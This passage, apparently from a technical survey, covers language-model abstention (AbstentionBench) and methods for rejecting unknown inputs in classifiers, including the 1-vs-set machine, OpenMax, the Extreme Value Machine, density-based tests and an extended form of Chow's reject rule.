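A language model can also receive an input for which none of its possible answers is right. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 such questions from 20 data sets. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion or concern events after the model's training. Others omit essential information, either from the question itself or from the background it refers to. For example, a dog owner might ask how much medicine to give at 5 mg per kilogram without stating the dog's weight.

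Such questions can look ordinary. Kirichenko and colleagues made some of them by deleting everything before the final question in standard mathematics and science problems. The wording and subject are still familiar, so these questions are closer to near unknowns than to far ones, and a test for unusual text would probably miss them.

AbstentionBench measured how often models abstained on questions that a model should not answer outright, counting any response that expressed uncertainty or pointed out the problem. Another language model judged the responses and agreed with human judgement 88% of the time. Across 20 models, results ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a set of medical cases with missing details. Model size made almost no difference, and Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well on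 average. More accurate models abstained better on some data sets and worse on others.

Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1, with versions that lacked this training, and found that abstention was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models. It fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training concentrates on. The models often invented missing information, or expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. Letting them reason for longer improved accuracy but generally reduced abstention further.

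The reward is a likely cause, because this kind of training mostly uses problems that have a checkable answer, so a model gains nothing by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues make a similar argument about tests that give no credit for "I don't know". In a separate comparison of Llama-based models saved at successive stages of training, the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers also lowered abstention. The models in these tests, which include GPT-4o and o1, are now well behind the best available, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems. The effect of the reward is more likely to persist wherever training still leaves out unanswerable questions.

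A model that fails to abstain may still have the relevant information. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to turn it into an explicit abstention. This would help explain why a carefully written system prompt, which adds nothing to the question, increased abstention in tests by Kirichenko and colleagues. They doubt, however, that prompting can make up for a basic inability to reason about uncertainty.

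## Rules that bound the region of acceptance

If no positive threshold on the posterior makes a classifier reject distant inputs, it needs a different kind of limit. Scheirer and colleagues proposed one, the 1-vs-set machine, in the paper that introduced open space risk. An ordinary linear support vector machine gives a class everything on one side of a plane. The 1-vs-set machine adds a second, parallel plane on the far side of the class and accepts only inputs between the two.

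### A slab in place of a half-space

Training starts from an ordinary linear support vector machine. The algorithm places the two planes so that they just touch the outermost training examples of the class. It then moves them step by step to minimize the error on the training data plus a penalty on the width of the slab. If r is this width divided by the width that the class's own examples take up, the main part of the penalty is

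r + 1/r

The penalty is lowest at r = 1 and rises to 2.5 at r = 2 or r = ½, so it discourages narrow slabs as well as wide ones. Finally, the planes move again by amounts that depend on two user-chosen settings called pressures.

With one measurement, a slab is an interval. Suppose the training data in the two-class example include 100 Bs, which would typically lie between −1.5 and 3.5. The far plane touches the largest of them. Because no training example lies beyond it, the last step moves the plane outward by the far pressure times the width of the class. Scheirer and colleagues used a far pressure of 4 in nearly all their experiments. The far plane would then end up at 3.5 + 4 × 5 = 23.5, so the machine would still label x = 20 as a B.

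With two or more measurements, even a narrow slab extends infinitely. Add a second measurement with the same distribution in both classes, and let the slab for B run from 0.69 to 3.33 on the first. The slab accepts an input with a first measurement of 1 and a second of 1,000,000 as B. Still, it removes most of the labelled open space. It covers 1.7% of a disc of radius 100, whereas an ordinary support vector machine labels about half of the disc B. Cevikalp and Triggs closed the open ends of a similar slab by adding a classifier that encloses the class on all sides.

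Scheirer and colleagues tested the machine on photographs. Each trial mixed 30 images of one class with 435 images of 87 other classes, only five of which had been included in training. A classifier that rejected every image would be right 94% of the time, so they used the F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of accepted images that belong to the class) and recall (the share of the class's images that are accepted). Across their object tests, the machine outperformed linear support vector machines by a statistically significant margin in all but one comparison. When training included only three other classes, it made 8,129 fewer false acceptances than the ordinary linear support vector machine.

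A test on faces showed that the slab's gain came from handling strangers. With 12 known people and no strangers, the slab did about as well as the ordinary machine, but it did significantly better once strangers were added.

### Scores that fall in every direction

The region of acceptance is completely bounded only if the score falls in every direction away from the training data. Scheirer, Jain and Boult introduced such scores in 2014 as "compact abating probability". "Abating" means the score for a class decreases with distance from its training examples, and "compact" means a threshold on the score encloses a finite region.

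The condition can be written as a limit on the score. If x is at least a distance D from every training example of class k, then

score of k at x ≤ g(D)

where g is a function that falls to zero as D grows. Suppose the classifier accepts x only if the score is at least δ, which is above zero. It then rejects every x so far from the data that g(D) is below δ. A score that falls but levels off above δ would not do, because the classifier would accept everything beyond that point.

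A kernel density estimate satisfies the condition. It places a small bell curve on every training example and averages their heights at x. If every example is at least D away from x, each curve's height at x is at most its height at distance D, and so is the average. With bell curves of standard deviation 0.5 and the earlier density threshold of 0.0133, the classifier never accepts an input more than 1.43 from the nearest training example.

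A limit on the distance to the nearest training example bounds the region of acceptance even more directly, because the classifier then accepts only inputs within that distance of an example. Hellman's neighbour vote has no such limit. At x = 1,000,000 in the two-class problem, the ten nearest examples are all Bs, so the vote is unanimous and the rule accepts the input.

*Towards Open World Recognition* extends the argument to weighted sums of abating scores and uses it to build a simple classifier, the Nearest Non-Outlier. The classifier applies a linear transformation learned from the data, then accepts an input only if it lies within a fixed distance of a class mean. In the largest test, with 500 known and 500 unknown ImageNet classes, its accuracy was almost 74% higher than the same classifier's without rejection. That baseline is easy to beat because it mislabels every unknown image.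 In a smaller test with a fairer comparison, adding a threshold on the softmax output to the baseline barely helped.

### Radial kernels and the sign of the bias

Many support vector machines use a radial kernel, which measures similarity by a bell curve centred on each training example. Since the curves fall to zero, such a machine seems to have a finite region of acceptance, and Scheirer and colleagues assumed in 2013 that it did. Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues (2016), in *Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition*, showed that this depends on one number. The machine's score for a class is

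f(x) = sum over training examples i of yᵢ αᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b

where yᵢ is +1 for examples of the class and −1 for all others, αᵢ is a weight that is never negative, and b is a constant called the bias. The machine accepts x if f(x) is positive. Far from all the examples every exponential is close to zero, so f(x) is close to b. If b is negative, the machine rejects all distant inputs. If b is positive, it accepts all of them. If b is exactly zero, the result depends on the data.

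Suppose the machine has one example of A at −1 and one of B at +1, both with a weight of 1, and γ is ½. With b = −0.1, it labels only the inputs between 0.08 and 3.1 as B. With b = +0.1, it labels everything as B except the inputs between −3.1 and −0.08, so it labels x = −20 as B.

Swapping the two classes reverses the sign of the bias b, so a machine trained on a pair of classes normally assigns all distant inputs to one of them. Consistent with this, Mendes Júnior and colleagues found that only about half of the machines trained on pairs of classes had a negative bias. Most machines trained to separate one class from all the rest had a negative bias. Their informal explanation is that the other classes tend to surround the one in question.

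To guarantee a negative bias, they added λb to the quantity that training minimizes and raised λ until b was negative. They compared their method with eight others on about twenty data sets, with 3 to 12 known classes. Their method ranked first on most measures, but the PI-SVM, which has no guaranteed bound, followed closely.

*Multi-class Open Set Recognition Using Probability of Inclusion* (Jain, Scheirer and Boult, 2014) introduced the PI-SVM. It converts the scores of an SVM with a radial kernel into probabilities, using a curve fitted to the lowest positive scores in training. Distant inputs all have the score b, so if b is positive and within the range of the fitted scores, the SVM may accept them all.

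The W-SVM, which Scheirer, Jain and Boult proposed along with compact abating probability, avoids this with two stages. As Geng and colleagues describe it, the first stage is a one-class SVM, which rejects any input too unlike the class it was trained on. The second separates that class from the others, which is necessary because the first may accept inputs from neighbouring classes. Without the first stage, the second may accept inputs far from any training data.

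### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult applied the same idea to deep networks. Their method, OpenMax, replaces only the final softmax of a trained network. It works on the activations, the class scores that the softmax would normally turn into probabilities. An image of a hammerhead shark produces a high activation for "hammerhead", but also fairly high ones for other sharks and large fish. OpenMax checks whether the whole pattern is typical of the class.

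Preparation takes three steps:

1. For each class, average the activations of the training images that the network classified correctly.
2. Measure the distance from each of these images to the average.
3. Fit a Weibull distribution to the largest distances. Bendale and Boult used the 20 largest.

According to extreme value theory, the Weibull distribution is one of the few distributions that the extremes of a large sample can follow. The fit gives a function F(d) that rises from 0 to 1 with distance d and serves as the probability that an input at that distance is an outlier.

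For a new image, OpenMax ranks the classes by activation and revises the highest a of them. It multiplies the activation of the class in place i by

w = 1 − ((a − i) / a) × F(d)

where d is the distance from the image's activations to that class's average. The amounts removed are added together to form the activation of a new class, "unknown". The softmax is then applied to the revised list. OpenMax rejects the image if "unknown" has the highest probability, or if the highest probability is below a second threshold. (The algorithm as printed has 1 − F(d) in place of F(d), which would penalize typical images and spare outliers. The explanation and the proof both require the version given here.)

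Suppose a network with three classes produces activations of 10, 4 and 2, and a is 3. For simplicity, let F be the same for every class.

| F | Revised activations | Activation of "unknown" | Most probable class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10, 4, 2 | 0 | class 1, 99.7% |
| 0.5 | 6.7, 3.3, 2 | 4 | class 1, 90% |
| 1 | 3.3, 2.7, 2 | 8 | unknown, 98% |

The ordinary softmax would give class 1 a probability of 99.7% in all three cases.

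Bendale and Boult offer a proof that OpenMax limits open space risk in the space of activations, but their proof fails if activations can be negative, as they usually can. If the activations are −10, −40 and −60 and F is 1, the revised values are −3.3, −26.7 and −60, and "unknown" gets −20, so class 1 has a probability of almost 100%. Multiplying the original activations by 1,000 brings that probability even closer to 100%, so the region of acceptance is infinite.

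OpenMax improved rejection in practice. Bendale and Boult tested it on AlexNet, which labels about 57% of ImageNet's validation images correctly. They combined 50,000 of those images with 15,000 images from 360 unknown classes and 15,000 of the fooling images made by Nguyen and colleagues. OpenMax handled 9,847 more images correctly than the network without rejection, a net gain equal to about a third of the unknown and fooling images. It handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with the best threshold, or 4.3% of the test images. The F-measure was 0.595 for OpenMax and 0.407 for a 1-vs-set machine trained on the same activations.

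The fooling images illustrate why the pattern of activations helps. One image, evolved to be classified as a baseball, had a softmax probability of 100% for that class. OpenMax reduced the probability to 0%, because evolution had raised the baseball activation without raising those of related classes. But the search had targeted softmax, and a search targeting OpenMax might find images that fool it. Bendale and Boult expected this to be harder, because an image would also need suitable scores for the 999 other classes. They conceded that OpenMax would miss an image of one kind of shark altered to be classified as a similar kind.

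### The Extreme Value Machine

OpenMax describes each class by a single average. Rudd, Jain and colleagues (2015), in *The Extreme Value Machine*, gave every training example its own region instead. For an example xᵢ, the machine finds the nearest training examples of other classes and halves their distances, since the midpoint is where a border between the two would lie. It fits a Weibull distribution to these half-distances, which yields a score for any new input x:

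score = exp(−(‖x − xᵢ‖ / λᵢ)^κᵢ)

The scale λᵢ and the shape κᵢ come from the fit. The score of a class is the highest score among its examples, and the machine rejects x if no class reaches a threshold δ. Each example therefore accepts inputs up to a distance of

λᵢ × (ln(1/δ))^(1/κᵢ)

With λ = 2, κ = 3 and δ = 0.05, this is 2.9. The machine then discards examples that others of the same class already cover. In the ImageNet experiment, between 25% and 30% of the examples remained.

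The size of each region depends on how far away the other classes are, not on how spread out the class itself is. If the As lay around −100 and the Bs around +100, the half-distances would be close to 100. Class B would then extend to about 200 even though its examples span only a few units, so its region would be finite but mostly open space.

In a test with 15 known letters of the alphabet and up to 11 unknown ones, the machine did about as well as the W-SVM and needed far fewer stored examples. On ImageNet, it started with 50 known classes and learned 150 more in stages, with up to 200 unknown classes in the test. It was far more accurate than the Nearest Non-Outlier throughout.

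For ImageNet, however, Rudd and colleagues had to replace ordinary distance with cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two feature vectors. Multiplying a feature vector by 1,000 doesn't change its direction, so the machine gives it the same label. The region of acceptance is therefore a set of infinite cones, which is unbounded in ordinary distance.

The number of half-distances used in each fit also matters a great deal, and extreme value theory does not determine it. Rudd and colleagues chose it by validation, which gave 75 for the letters (0.5% of the training data) and 33,998 for ImageNet (about half of the data), though half of a data set is hard to regard as its extremes. They replied that both numbers come to about 0.17 per feature and class, but for the letters this requires counting all 26 classes, including the 11 left out of training.

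### Newer methods

Boult's group has continued this line of work with *GHOST* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025), which replaces the Weibull fit with a Gaussian model and reports statistically significant gains in large-scale tests. The paper also objects that overall figures hide differences between classes, since a method can handle unknown inputs well near some known classes and badly near others. Its results are not directly comparable with those of OpenMax because it uses other measures, such as AUROC.

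Some of the strongest recent detectors do not bound the region of acceptance. In a ReLU network, the maximum logit can grow without limit as an input is scaled up, so requiring a minimum logit does not bound the region. The versions of the Mahalanobis distance that did best in the tests by Rozumnyi and colleagues also leave it unbounded, because they ignore the length of the feature vectors. Benchmarks consist of ordinary images, and a bound would affect few of them. Good benchmark results are therefore weak evidence that a detector would reject a very distant input, and proving that a detector has a bound does equally little to show that it would perform well on the benchmarks.

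### Different inputs with the same features

A rule that accepts only a bounded region of feature space can still accept an unbounded region of input space. Suppose a network's only feature is max(0, x). Every negative input then has the feature value 0, so a classifier that accepts a typical example of class A at x = −1 also accepts x = −1,000,000. Even if the classifier accepts only the feature value 0, it accepts every input x ≤ 0.

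Deep networks discard information in the same way, though less completely, and no rule applied to their features can recover it. *Towards Open World Recognition* includes a theorem that a bound survives a linear projection to fewer dimensions, but the proof considers only inputs inside a ball of fixed size. Without that limit, an interval in the first measurement becomes an endless strip when the second measurement is restored, like the slab of the 1-vs-set machine. The paper warns that open space risk in the original space may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions removed.

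### Unknown images with a higher density

Estimating the density of the images themselves would avoid this loss of information. Deep generative models can do this, but in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick and colleagues found that models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs gave a higher density to house numbers from SVHN than to photographs like those in their training data. A density threshold that accepts the photographs would therefore accept the house numbers too. For one type of model, the researchers showed that this would happen whatever parameter values it learned. They suggested that the models capture low-level statistics of images rather than their content.

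Even a correct density for known inputs can be higher on unknown inputs, as a simplified example shows. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Suppose that for known inputs each value is independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density is then proportional to exp(−L²/2), where L² is the sum of the squared values, and for known inputs L² is nearly always within 10% of 3,072. Unknown inputs with the same mean but half the standard deviation, like low-contrast photographs, have an L² of around 768, so their density is about 10⁵⁰⁰ times higher.

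Distance to the nearest training example is misleading in the same way. Two known inputs in this example are typically about 78 apart, but an unknown input is only about 62 from any known one. A distance limit large enough to accept new inputs of the known kind encloses a finite region, but that region also contains nearly all the unknown inputs.

In this example, a designer could also reject inputs whose density is unusually high. Nalisnick and colleagues noted that generative models can detect unknown inputs if they use other measures or are trained differently.

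### Density depends on the coordinates

Better density models would not remove another difficulty, according to Le Lan and Dinh in *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020). Density is probability per unit of measurement, so stretching the scale in one place lowers the density there, and compressing it raises the density. If y is a smooth increasing function of x, then

density at y = density at x / (rate of change of y with x)

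A change of units multiplies the density at every input by the same factor, so adjusting the threshold corrects for it. An uneven change of scale can alter which inputs count as rare. In the two-class example, the density at x = 0 is 0.242, about 18 times the density at x = 3.33. The earlier change of scale, y = x / (1 + |x|), compresses the line by a factor of almost 19 at x = 3.33 and not at all at x = 0. The density is then 0.248 at x = 3.33 and still 0.242 at x = 0, so x = 0 is now the rarer input.

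Replacing each input x with y, the share of known inputs that lie below x, removes all differences in density. The values of y are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so every known input has a density of exactly 1, whether it lies between the two classes or far out in a tail. No density threshold can then single out any of them, even though the replacement loses no information.

No such change of scale affects the posteriors or the decisions of Chow's rule. To reject rare inputs, a designer has to choose coordinates in which rarity is meaningful, and the data alone cannot determine that choice. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* recommends building such prior knowledge into the method explicitly.

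### Setting the limit without unknown examples

Even with suitable coordinates, someone has to decide how far the region of acceptance extends. A tight limit rejects genuine but unusual inputs. In one of Bendale and Boult's examples, a training image labelled "agama", a kind of lizard, also contained a jeep. OpenMax rejected the label "agama" for the whole image, but recognised both the lizard and the jeep when each was cropped into its own image. *Towards Open World Recognition* notes that a threshold strict enough to eliminate open space risk may leave a classifier with little or no ability to recognise new examples of its own classes.

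For most of these methods, the threshold is set by treating some available classes as unknown. The Nearest Non-Outlier and the Extreme Value Machine are trained on part of the known classes, and their threshold is the one that works best across those classes and the ones left out. For OpenMax, Bendale and Boult set the threshold using a sample of images from outside the known classes, but no fooling images.

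The result depends on which classes stand in for the unknown ones. Suppose a designer sets an upper limit for class B using a held-out class with mean 20 and standard deviation 1. Any limit between 6 and 15 separates the two almost perfectly, so the test gives no basis for choosing among them. Yet the classifier will accept a later unknown input at 8 if the limit is 10 and reject it if the limit is 6.

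Other methods calculate the threshold from assumptions about the unknown classes. Jain and colleagues set the threshold to the probability that an input is unknown, which a designer would have to guess. In the letter experiment, Rudd and colleagues used a formula that includes the number of classes in the test, which isn't known when a classifier is in use. The formula gives a threshold of 0.07 with 15 known letters and all 26 in the test, and 0 with no unknown letters.

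## One decision rule for ambiguous and unknown inputs

Chow's comparison of expected losses can also set a threshold for rejecting unknown inputs, if the designer specifies how common they are, where they fall in the input space, and the loss from labeling them.

Let a share q of all inputs come from an unknown source with density u(x), while the rest come from the known classes with density p(x). A wrong label on a known input costs 1, rejecting a known input costs r, and labelling an unknown input costs c. Correct labels and rejected unknown inputs cost nothing. Weighted by how often x occurs, the two options cost

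best label: (1 − q) p(x) (1 − m(x)) + q u(x) c

rejection: (1 − q) p(x) r

where m(x) is again the largest posterior among the known classes. Dividing both by (1 − q) p(x) gives the rule, which is to reject x when

(1 − m(x)) + c × q/(1 − q) × u(x)/p(x) > r

The first term measures ambiguity and the second measures novelty. If q is 0, the second term disappears and the rule becomes Chow's rule with r as the threshold t. Where p(x) is zero and u(x) is not, the second term is infinite, so the rule rejects these inputs, which Chow's proof left out.

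If u is constant, the second term depends only on the input density. For an input whose class is otherwise certain, the rule then rejects when

p(x) < c q u / ((1 − q) r)

This is the density test of Dubuisson and Masson, with a formula for the threshold C, which they had to choose by other means. The combined rule is slightly stricter than two separate tests because it adds the two terms. At r = 0.1, an input with a 6% chance of error and a novelty term of 0.05 passes each test, but the combined rule rejects it.

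### The two-class example with 5% unknown inputs

Suppose the two normal classes have means −1 and +1, and 5% of inputs are unknown and spread evenly between −50 and 50, so that u is 0.01. With c = 1 and r = 0.1, the novelty term is 0.000526 / p(x). Between −50 and 50, the rule accepts only inputs whose distance from zero is between 1.11 and 3.69. The inner limit is almost the same as Chow's 1.10, because inputs there are common and the novelty term is tiny. Chow's rule has no outer limit, but only about 0.4% of known inputs lie beyond 3.69.

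Of 1,000 inputs, 50 are unknown. Chow's rule labels 49 of them, and the extended rule labels about 3. The extended rule also rejects about 9 more of the 950 known inputs than Chow's rule does, but it lowers the average loss per input from 0.115 to 0.069.

The unknown inputs that the rule still labels lie among the known ones. At x = 2, only about one input in 235 is unknown, so rejecting everything there would increase the expected loss.

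These results depend heavily on the assumed source. In the table below, q, c and r stay the same and only u changes.

| Assumed source of unknown inputs | Distance from zero at which the rule accepts | Known inputs lost to the outer limit | Decision at x = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even, −50 to 50 | 1.11 to 3.69, and beyond 50 | 0.4% | reject |
| Even, −500 to 500 | 1.10 to 4.45, and beyond 500 | 0.03% | reject |
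| Even, −5 to 5 | 1.26 to 2.60, and beyond 5 | 5.5% | label B |
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 10 | 1.15 to 3.14 | 1.6% | reject |
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 1 | everything beyond 1.38 | none | label B |
| Normal, mean 6, standard deviation 1 | 1.10 to 3.49 above zero, everything beyond 1.10 below | 0.3% | reject |

Wherever the assumed source produces no inputs, the rule reduces to Chow's rule. If the designer assumes that unknown inputs are spread evenly from −50 to 50, the classifier therefore labels x = 60 as B. A source concentrated around zero removes the outer limit, because distant inputs are then even rarer among unknown inputs than among known ones. The source centred on 6 behaves like the earlier garbage class, so the rule still accepts inputs on the far side of A.

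A wrong guess about where unknown inputs lie can make the extension useless. If the designer assumes they are spread evenly but they actually lie among the known inputs, the outer limit stops almost none of them, just as with the density test.

Errors in q and c matter less than errors in the shape of u. The rule uses q and c only in the product c × q/(1 − q) × u(x), so lowering c tenfold has the same effect as spreading the unknown inputs over ten times the range. In the example, either change moves the outer limit only from 3.69 to 4.45.

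### Does Bayes' theorem need a closed set of classes?

The extended rule also bears on the claim by Mahdavi and Carvalho that a classifier cannot properly apply Bayes' theorem when some classes are missing. But any list of classes becomes complete with the addition of one more entry, "none of these". Its posterior is

P(unknown | x) = q u(x) / (q u(x) + (1 − q) p(x))

This is an ordinary use of the theorem, and the extended rule follows from it, but q and u have to be assumed. In the example, if unknown inputs are spread evenly from −50 to 50, an input at x = 20 is almost certainly unknown. If they instead come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the probability that the same input is unknown is below one in a billion. The training data are identical in both cases, so they give no reason to prefer either answer. Dalitz's version of the objection, that the training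 data provide no distribution for the class "unknown", is therefore the accurate one.

The claim is right about one common practice, detecting unknown inputs with posteriors calculated over the known classes only. Suppose the full posteriors are 9% for A, 81% for B and 10% for unknown at one input, and 1%, 9% and 90% at another. Leaving out the unknown class and rescaling gives 10% for A and 90% for B at both, so no threshold on the rescaled posteriors can separate the two inputs.

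Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) prove a general version of this in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*. For any fixed threshold on the largest known-class posterior, there are class probabilities for which its decision differs from the best rule's. They also point out that the maximum logit can fail, because it contains no information about the unknown source.

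They also describe the best rule for this setting as the opposite of Chow's, because it rejects when the largest posterior is high. That is misleading, because the cut-off in their formula varies by input and depends on the probability of "unknown". The formula therefore does not mean that an input is more suspicious when the classifier is more confident.

### Why one score is not enough

Franc, Průša and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derived the extended rule in a slightly more general form. Known-class errors can have different costs, and rejecting an unknown input can have a cost too, in which case c is the difference between labelling it and rejecting it. They also treated two problems that avoid setting these costs. In one, the user fixes the smallest share of known inputs to accept and the largest share of unknown inputs to let through,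 and asks for the fewest errors on the accepted known inputs. In the other, the user limits the share of accepted inputs that are unknown. Both have a solution of the same form, which is to reject when

(expected loss of the best label) + μ × u(x)/p(x)

exceeds a threshold, with random choices at the threshold where needed. Only μ and the threshold differ between the problems. A detector that outputs a single number has already fixed μ, so it can suit only some users.

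They illustrated this with three known classes on a line, centred on −1, 1 and 3, and unknown inputs packed tightly around 3, the centre of the third class. The rule had to accept at least 70% of known inputs and at most 20% of unknown ones.

| Score used | Error rate on accepted known inputs | AUROC for detecting unknown inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio only | 15.7% | 0.88 |
| Probability of error only | cannot meet both limits | 0.76 |
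| Fixed mixture, μ = 0.2 | 14.3% | 0.86 |
| Both, with μ chosen for the task | 13.3% | 0.88 |

The density ratio is the best possible detector of unknown inputs here, but it leaves more errors than either mixture. A benchmark that reports only AUROC would not show this. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) notes that current measures still largely treat mistakes on known classes separately from unknown inputs, even when a method is meant to handle both.

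On real images the gain was much smaller. Franc and colleagues combined the largest softmax output with a nearest-neighbour score and tested the pair on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 images as unknown inputs. When the rule accepted 80% of known images and at most 21% of unknown ones, the error rate on accepted known images was 0.68% for softmax alone, 0.67% for the neighbour score and 0.65% for the pair. Franc and colleagues chose μ and the threshold on the same inputs they used to measure errors. Because those choices can include using only one score, the pair cannot do worse than either score alone under this procedure.

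### Adding the scores or multiplying them

Before these derivations, Xia and Bouganis had proposed a way to combine two scores in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022). Their method, SIRC, multiplies them. Using the largest softmax output as m(x) and a second score s(x) that tends to be low for unknown inputs, it rejects when

(1 − m(x)) × (1 + exp(−b(s(x) − a)))

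is too large. The constants a and b come from the mean and spread of s on known inputs, so the method needs no unknown examples.

When s is high, the second factor is close to 1 and the rule is nearly Chow's. When s is low, the second factor is larger and magnifies the first, which measures the classifier's uncertainty. But if the first factor is zero, the product is also zero, and SIRC accepts the input whatever finite value s takes. This happens at x = 20 in the two-class example, where a computer rounds the posterior of B to exactly 1. In the extended rule, the novelty term alone can be enough to reject this input.

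*SCOD* (Franc, Paplham and Průša, 2024) compared sums and products on ImageNet. Its measure, for which lower is better, gives equal weight to the error rate on accepted known images and the share of unknown images accepted, then averages the result over all levels of known-image acceptance. The ratio u(x)/p(x) was estimated from labelled samples of the unknown images, which a designer would rarely have.

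| Rule | SSB-hard | NINCO | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax output alone | 17.5 | 13.6 | 12.2 |
| Density ratio alone | 14.1 | 14.0 | 11.8 |
| Product, usual constants | 13.2 | 10.9 | 10.5 |
| Sum, constants from the formula | 6.1 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Product, constants tuned on the test images | 6.6 | 6.6 | 7.5 |
| Sum, constants tuned on the test images | 5.9 | 6.7 | 4.2 |

The sum does much better than the product with constants a designer could use in practice. With the best constants for each rule, the two perform almost equally on two of the three sets. Most of the sum's advantage therefore comes from having a formula for the weight, and less from adding instead of multiplying.

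That formula works only if the second score estimates the density ratio itself. Most existing detectors only rank inputs, so their scores have no natural scale. When Franc and colleagues combined such detectors with softmax, SIRC sometimes performed better than the sum.

Narasimhan and colleagues had mixed results for the same reason. They replaced the true ratio in the extended rule with existing scores and tested the rule on ImageNet against eight sets of unknown images. When the second score measured the part of an image's features that lies outside the directions typical of the training data, the rule beat all the other methods on five of the sets. When the second score was based on the overall size of the features, the rule did worse than the plain softmax output on all eight.

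### Estimating the ratio from inputs in use

A designer who cannot describe the unknown source may still be able to record the inputs that a classifier receives. These come from a mixture of known and unknown inputs with density

w(x) = (1 − q) p(x) + q u(x)

Rearranging this gives

q/(1 − q) × u(x)/p(x) = w(x) / ((1 − q) p(x)) − 1

The novelty term therefore depends only on q and the ratio w(x)/p(x), and the recorded inputs don't need labels. A second classifier, trained to distinguish recorded inputs from training inputs, can estimate the ratio. If it is trained on equal numbers of each and gives an input a 75% chance of being recorded, the estimated ratio is 0.75/0.25 = 3.

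The share q is harder to find. In regions where no unknown inputs fall, w(x)/p(x) takes its lowest possible value, 1 − q, so q is one minus the lowest ratio. This works only if such regions exist. If part of the unknown source had exactly the same distribution as the known inputs, the calculation would count that part as known.

The number of unknown inputs is hard to estimate precisely near the limits of the acceptance region. In the two-class example with unknown inputs spread evenly from −50 to 50, about 112 of 100,000 recorded inputs would fall within 0.05 of either outer limit, at −3.69 and 3.69. About 102 of them would be known inputs. The choice between accepting and rejecting should depend on the other 10, but that excess is no larger than the usual random variation in such a count. Unknown inputs near x = 20 would be easy to detect because no known inputs fall there.

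POSCOD, the method of Franc and colleagues, follows this approach but caps the probability that an input came from the training set. An ordinary classifier can put this probability as high as 100%, which is too high here because even the most typical known inputs also appear among the recorded ones. If the two sets are the same size and half the recorded inputs are unknown, the correct probability never exceeds two thirds. POSCOD uses a curve that levels off at this maximum and learns the maximum from the data, which also gives q.

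On the three ImageNet tests above, it scored 6.4, 7.4 and 4.4, about as well as the sum with labelled unknown samples. However, the conditions were favourable, because half the recorded images were unknown and came from the same collections as the unknown test images.

### Auxiliary outliers

Another source of evidence is a set of unrelated images, usually called auxiliary outliers. Outlier exposure, for example, includes them when training the classifier. In the extended rule, the outliers stand in for u, so, like a garbage class, they may be a poor guide if later unknown inputs look different from them.

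Narasimhan and colleagues tested this dependence with a network trained on CIFAR-100. Their measure adds 0.75 for each accepted unknown image and 0.25 for each misclassified known one, divides the total by the number of accepted images, and averages the result over rejection rates. Half the test images were unknown, and the source of outliers was 300,000 random images from outside CIFAR-100. The results for two kinds of unknown test image were as follows.

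| Method | Outliers in training? | House numbers | Resized photographs of scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax output | no | 0.318 | 0.392 |
| SIRC, better version for each column | no | 0.270 | 0.387 |
| Extended rule with an existing second score, better version for each column | no | 0.204 | 0.294 |
| Outlier exposure | yes | 0.312 | 0.204 |
| Extended rule with a learned ratio | yes | 0.289 | 0.187 |

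Outlier exposure nearly halved the cost on the scenes but barely changed it on the house numbers. The learned ratio did best on the scenes, but on the house numbers it did worse than a rule that used no outliers.

The extended rule with a learned ratio was best in only three of the ten tests in which the outliers differed from the test images. It was best in five of seven when the outliers came from the same source as the unknown test images, even though outliers made up only 10% of the unlabelled training mixture. A small sample of outliers from the same source as the unknown inputs can therefore be more useful than a large sample from elsewhere.

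### What known-class data cannot teach

Without recorded inputs or suitable outliers, a learner has only labelled examples of the known classes. Suppose half of all future inputs are unknown. If the unknown inputs all lie between 1.5 and 2, the best rule rejects that interval. If they all lie near 100, the best rule accepts the interval between 1.5 and 2. The training data are the same in both cases, so any given learner produces the same classifier in both. That classifier differs from the best rule in at least one case, however much data the learner has.

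Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) formalized this kind of argument in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* They call detection learnable if some algorithm, trained only on known inputs, approaches the best classifier in its family as the data grow. The same rate of approach must hold for every permitted pair of known and unknown sources. If every pair is permitted, detection is not learnable for any family whose classifiers differ in which inputs they reject. Franc and colleagues proved the same when the classifier must also avoid mistakes on known classes.

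The simplest obstacle is that known and unknown inputs can overlap. A classifier can keep every known input by accepting everything or stop every unknown one by rejecting everything, but it cannot do both where known and unknown inputs share the same x. The best compromise depends on the share of unknown inputs, and the training data contain no unknown inputs from which to estimate it.

Ruling out overlap is not enough. Detection remains unlearnable if three conditions hold:

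1. For every input, some classifier in the family rejects it.
2. The family has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs whose acceptance or rejection it can set in every possible combination.
3. There is no upper limit on how many different inputs a classifier in the family can accept.

Typical neural networks meet all three conditions when inputs can take infinitely many values. A finite VC dimension normally makes ordinary classification learnable, so the result shows how much harder the problem becomes without examples of one side. Fang and colleagues proved that, for fully connected networks and for thresholds on their softmax outputs, detection without overlap is learnable with a suitable network if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

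Digital images satisfy that condition, but this helps little in practice. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels can take about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ values. The theorem guarantees success eventually, but no training set could cover much of a space that large.

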